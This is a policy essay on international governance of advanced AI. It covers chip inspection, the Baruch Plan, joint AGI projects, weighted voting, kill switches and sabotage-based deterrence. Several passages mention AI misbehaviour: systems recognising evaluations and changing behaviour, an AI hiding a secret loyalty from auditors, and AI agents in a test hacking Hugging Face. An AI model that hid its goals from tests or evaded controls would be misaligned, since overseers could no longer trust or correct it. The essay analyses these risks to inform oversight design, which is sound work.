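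Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, and most methods for this still need years of research. One of the more promising methods limits the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chatbot that answers questions sends out little except text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but give the group only a narrow connection to the outside. The group could then still serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run.

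Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. After four years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about an eightieth of that, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in 18 days. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its limit on unmonitored chips until it was inspecting home computers. Nuclear inspectors have not faced this problem, because a bomb still needs several kilograms of plutonium or uranium.

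The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods and better chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Such monitoring may be feasible for the roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies. But inspectors could easily miss a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers.

The draft also assumes that existing AI systems cannot do much to advance AI research, which seemed reasonable in August 2025. If they can, inspectors would have to check what permitted models are working on as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder. AI systems have since taken on much more of the work at leading labs, so this part of the plan already needs revising.

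### What inspectors would learn

Inspection can also give a rival the knowledge it needs to race. Under the draft, inspectors could not take data away from a training site, but the technical body would pass everything it learned to both the American and Chinese governments. Companies in each country would have reason to fear that the other country was learning their methods. Armed forces would object even more strongly. The draft would allow them less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, but a government would probably choose such a site for a forbidden project.

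Scher and Thiergart hope that special hardware will eventually confirm what a chip is doing without revealing any code or data. Current chips may not be secure enough for this if a well-equipped state is trying to cheat. Limits on connections are available sooner and don't require inspectors to read any code.

### Punishing a great power

Penalties under the draft would start with trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. If these failed, or if there was no time for them, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a forbidden project by sabotaging its computers, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

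Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China do, and if either bombed the other's data centres, the attack could start a nuclear war. Neither could rely on the other's promise not to retaliate once the bombs had fallen. The threat of bombing would not deter either country if neither expected the other to carry it out.

The agency would also have little power over the two leading countries in other ways. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site would need the consent of the whole council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. The agency would have something like a Leviathan's power over other countries, because the council could amend the treaty without their consent, and any country that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and remain open to attack.

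A member could also leave with a year's notice, provided that it first gave up or disabled its large clusters, but a great power could refuse to do either. Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements that would not require bombs. Each side could hold a switch that permanently shut down the other's data centres, or chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. But a side that planned to break the treaty might use its switch first, so the switches could create fear of a surprise attack.

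Inspection might be enough despite this weakness if the two governments would race only out of fear of each other. The weakness matters a great deal if either expects to control a superintelligence and gain by cheating. The plan relies on both governments coming to fear superintelligence itself. Scher and colleagues admit that neither was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

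### The founding problem

An agency is meant to let rivals cooperate without trusting each other. But to create one, they must disclose their AI chips, admit foreign inspectors and stop their best projects before they know whether the system works. People leaving Hobbes's state of nature face the same difficulty, since whoever disarms first is at the mercy of the rest. The United States and the Soviet Union failed at this stage after 1946, when they could not agree on the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy.

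A common answer is to start small. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path that begins with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. Secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs would follow. The two countries would then test inspection methods, and the full ban would begin only after that.

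A side loses little from early steps like these if the other side cheats. In the worked example, where being attacked means a loss of 20, a side should hold back only if it puts the chance of an attack below about 12 per cent. If the loss is only 6, it should hold back at any chance below 67 per cent. Rivals who deeply distrust each other can therefore take small steps, but the last step, giving up their most advanced projects, remains a large one. Small steps also take time. Negotiations for the nuclear arms treaty START took nine years, on and off. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds every year, it would fall by a factor of almost 20,000 in that time.

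Each side could also use its own satellites and spies, as the superpowers did under their nuclear treaties, and so would not have to trust the agency's staff. The draft forbids members from interfering with such monitoring. Satellites can find a large data centre by its size and heat, but they cannot show whether it is training a new model or running an existing one.

It would be best to begin with only two states, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The two could use that time to bring in other countries, offering chips to those that joined and imposing sanctions on those that refused. This requires far less agreement than a treaty among 190 states, though most of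 the world would live under rules written by two governments.

### The risk of authoritarian rule

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that concentrates AI chips in a few places, monitors training and tracks researchers. They think the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. This comparison assumes that somebody could control it, but their main argument for a halt is that probably nobody could.

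A better defence is that the system would be much narrower than Bostrom's Panopticon. It would monitor data centres and thousands of specialists, but no one else. It would stay that narrow only if the restrictions on research worked. If algorithms kept improving, the agency would either fail at its task or have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues themselves consider morally undesirable.

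### Where governments stand in late 2026

Governments have so far agreed mainly to talk. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel, which gives all countries the same evidence about AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country can take part. In September 2026 the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared the same day that AI must stay under human control. Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

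Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. When President Xi visited Washington that week, the two countries agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence" Dialogue, but "Super Intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). In November the two presidents met in Shenzhen and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Scher and colleagues recommend small first steps like these,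 but the agreements include no limits on training and no inspections.

China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Its founding agreement was signed by 29 countries on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape the rules for AI outside the UN, and lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil among the founders. Its stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, and the founding announcements mention no inspectors or penalties. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres said at the launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". That principle would be hard to reconcile with a council of two.

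Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks that includes independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify the risks. His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

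The panel, the Global Dialogue and China's new organisation have no known power to compel states, and the agreements between Trump and Xi do not provide for enforcement. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, and it can authorise sanctions and war. But the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for limiting AI, can each veto its decisions, so it could enforce limits against almost any country except them.

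## A single international project to build AGI

Inspection leaves rival projects running, so each government has to keep judging what the others might do. A single project would remove the rivals if every country obeyed a ban on building AGI elsewhere. Inspectors would still have to look for secret projects, and members would newly have to worry that one of them might take control of the shared project.

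### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a monopoly of this kind for nuclear energy in 1946, when no other country had an atomic bomb. The design came from a report by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of its ideas. They thought inspection alone would not be enough. If countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for, and able scientists would not want to spend their careers as policemen.

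Their Atomic Development Authority would instead control the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence. Any national plant for enriching uranium would break the rules, so an inspector who found one would not need to ask about its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the plants on its own soil would gain little over the others and would alert them well before it had any bombs.

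President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls worked. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months. Controls would follow, and the veto would stay.

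Each order suited the country that proposed it. The American order required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to an authority with a pro-American majority while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet order required the United States to disarm in exchange for a promise. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

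A compromise over the veto probably would not have saved the plan, because Stalin already had a bomb programme and showed no wish to stop it. Acheson came to think Baruch's clause did harm, since Moscow could see it only as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance to back an American threat of war.

### MAGIC and the "CERN for AI"

The closest equivalent for AI is a plan by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, for a consortium that would be exclusive, focused on safety, secure and collective. Exclusive means that nobody else could train a model with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would order cloud companies to block larger training runs, check on one another, and restrict sales of AI chips to countries that stayed out. They would now also have to decide what to do about the many existing models above that limit.

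MAGIC would begin its safety work with models about as capable as GPT-4, and try to match their abilities in systems that researchers could prove safe. It would build something more capable only after succeeding, and would otherwise pause. Hausenloy and colleagues admit there is little evidence yet for such designs. The research could also be dangerous. For example, a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model might make the largest existing models much more powerful if it leaked.

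Security would therefore be very strict. The laboratory would have no connection to the internet and might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Researchers would accept monitoring of their private lives, the threat of prison for leaks, and a ban on similar work after they left. Any country could join and share the benefits, which would at first be scientific discoveries such as new medicines. But few member countries would have their own people working on the most advanced research, so the rest would have to trust a laboratory they could not enter.

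Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, calls MAGIC a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The comparison is misleading, because CERN's members share the cost of machines that few countries would buy alone, and no treaty stops anyone else from building an accelerator. *CERN for AI*, from the European think tank CFG, is closer to the original. It proposes one centre for researchers, up to five for computing, and public research that companies could build on. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, uses the name in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* for something in between, a single civilian project in which many countries and companies pool their resources. A laboratory modelled on CERN might do excellent safety research, but it would leave all the existing rivals in the race and could add another.

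### Votes and ownership

Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how MAGIC's members would vote. The philosopher William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, proposes detailed rules in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His model is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how the United States shared power in Intelsat without losing control. The United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes at the start in 1964, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent, so it had to win over some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions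 but not block them.

MacAskill's project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and divide ownership as follows.

| Owner | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 52% | Yes |
| **The other eight founders, together** | 15% | Yes |
| **Later investors** | 23% | Countries only, not companies |
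| **All countries that keep the training rules** | 10% | Unclear |

The United States could make most decisions alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model or changing the AI's basic rules, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could meet the first condition alone if companies bought all of the 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, because it would then have 52 of the 77 votes, just over two-thirds. The second condition is the main check, since any four allies could use it to block a decision. MacAskill's draft treaty omits that condition, perhaps by oversight, and the allies would be wise to restore it.

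MacAskill would also make the monopoly narrower than MAGIC's. Members could train models above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project if the project approved and could check that the models were not learning to automate AI research. In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he argues for limiting only dangerous abilities and speeding up helpful ones, such as forecasting. This would leave industry much freer, though he is unsure whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from helpful ones.

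China could join later, but MacAskill assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. Countries that stayed out but followed the training rules would get a share of the profits, cheap access to the AI, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. China might still see the project as a merger of its rivals. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The aim is a lead big enough to let the project slow down at dangerous moments, though outsiders would see the lead long before they saw any slowdown.

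### How a joint project could become a tyranny

A project that succeeded might end up ruling its members. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this could happen without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide what goals to give the AI and how the AI should act when those goals were unclear. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board would hold a decisive lead. It could automate the economy, raise an army and perhaps disarm every other power without bloodshed. Governments would regain their power only if the board chose to return it.

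Someone could also take that power from the board. Staff who trained the AI could secretly make it loyal to themselves or to their director. The host country could send soldiers to the data centres. A thief who copied the model would immediately have what the project had spent years building. Because the project would have a monopoly, nobody else would have a comparable AI to defend themselves with.

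Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a joint project to become a world government, because the company's own government starts out much stronger and can step in. Fewer outsiders could do the same to a joint project, which might include the whole chip supply chain and most of the countries able to threaten it. That more complete monopoly would also be harder to restrain. But a government inside a joint project could resist a partner that turned authoritarian, and it would not have that position in an American project. Forethought's writers are divided or unsure about centralisation. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging the West's projects would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

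### Safeguards once the AI does the work

In *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh look for an answer in republican constitutions, which divide power so that no office can act alone. In an AGI project, one body could set the AI's goals, a second train it, a third audit it, and a fourth stop the work.

Divided powers restrain a human ruler partly because he needs thousands of officials and soldiers, some of whom may refuse an illegal order. An AI that did their jobs might obey every order. If all four bodies relied on copies of the same model, one hidden flaw or loyalty in it could compromise all four. The auditors would be safer with an AI from an independent developer, but a monopoly rules that out. The project could let the auditors build their own AI, but that would create a small race inside the monopoly.

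A simpler weakness of weighted voting is that members could ignore the result, so MacAskill adds physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and give each founder a part. Unlocking them would take two-thirds of the founders.

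Acheson and Lilienthal also wanted several sites, but they could count on a delay between the seizure of a uranium plant and the first bomb. A government that seized a working data centre might use the AI the same day. Splitting the weights would protect a stored model better than a running one, which has to be unlocked. Kill switches look more useful because a government could use one without understanding what the AI was doing, but it would have to act before anyone copied the model elsewhere or disabled the switch. If each founder could use the switches alone, each would have a veto over the whole project and could threaten to use it in an unrelated dispute.

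Publishing the rules for the AI's behaviour would help guard against secret loyalties, because outsiders could object to a bad rule before training began. MacAskill wants the rules to forbid loyalty to any one country or person. But outsiders would also need to know whether the trained AI followed the rules. Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. An AI with a secret loyalty would have a strong reason to hide it during tests.

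All these safeguards are strongest early, while the project still depends on people and its members can still stop it. MacAskill proposes replacing the treaty with a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat made a similar change in 1973, when new agreements capped the American vote at 40 per cent and began to move management away from an American company. But the United States had no decisive lead over its partners then. A country that controlled superintelligence could refuse to renegotiate, so its allies should get the terms they need before AGI exists.

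### Reducing fear without a single builder

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that rivals could restrain each other by sabotage. A state that saw a rival nearing a decisive lead would disrupt the rival's project, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Since each side would expect sabotage, neither would try for such a lead. States would have to give up trying to race ahead in secret, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happened inside them. No authority would decide whether an attack was justified.

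Deterrence of this kind requires rivals to know when to attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, gives reasons to expect that China could follow American progress, because it has capable spies and American AI projects probably can't keep them out. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A government might wait for certainty and act too late, or act on suspicion and start a war over an ordinary training run, so the fear of a first strike would remain.

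The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would make mutual sabotage part of a treaty. In its recommended scenario, "Plan A", published in July 2026, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Companies publish their AI research, which lets dozens of others catch up, so nobody gets a decisive lead. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, said that each country would regulate its own companies and the others could check, without a global regulator.

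Unlike a complete ban on new chips, Plan A would let the world keep building data centres during the slow years, so if the deal collapsed, the race might restart with ten or a hundred times as much compute. States would therefore have to give their rivals a way to destroy any data centres built after the deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* mentions two ways of doing this. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new centres, or the United States could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where they could be attacked without killing anyone or starting a world war. How much the extra compute matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* observes that a faster race adds little risk if the original one was 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, but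 could add a great deal if the figure was 10 per cent.

In the LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic doubts that states would accept these terms and complains that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. When a Chinese company in the scenario finds a promising but risky way for AI to learn on the job, the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until both agree to ban it. In nuclear deterrence, radar can show whether missiles are coming, but a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts who disagree. A country that depended less on AI could also break the deal on purpose, because the resulting destruction would hurt its rival more.

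One of Plan A's authors replied that even an unstructured deal would be better than the present race, and invited the critic to suggest a better procedure. The comparison is fair, but a leader would want to know the procedure before deciding whether to let a rival switch off much of the economy. The critic also fears surveillance, because most AI would run on computers that governments could monitor. Plan A promises not to keep records of some private use, but by the critic's figures this would cover only about 0.1 per cent of the permitted computing power. The author answered that the plan could protect far more and still work. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does.

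MacAskill's other proposal, from a 2026 research note for Forethought, is much less demanding. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI work for one month when an expert panel judges that AI is about to improve explosively. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates to a convention, which would draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and the protection of democracy. A country that kept racing would lose its seat and gain at most a month. The greater danger is that the United States would sign the treaties and ignore them once it had the power to. MacAskill replies that it might keep its word anyway, or that the convention could require an international project to do all further development, which would bring back the problems of a monopoly.

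Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies that sell shares to people and governments all over the world, so that a country could profit from a foreign company's success. The host country would give up some of the profits and the freedom to treat the company as a purely national asset, while other countries would accept that the host makes the laws. Some readers object that the plan would give founders and early investors an enormous share of the future. The plan also gives foreign shareholders little protection if the host nationalises the company. They could sue, but probably in the host's own courts, and a government with superintelligence might not care whether anyone invested there again.
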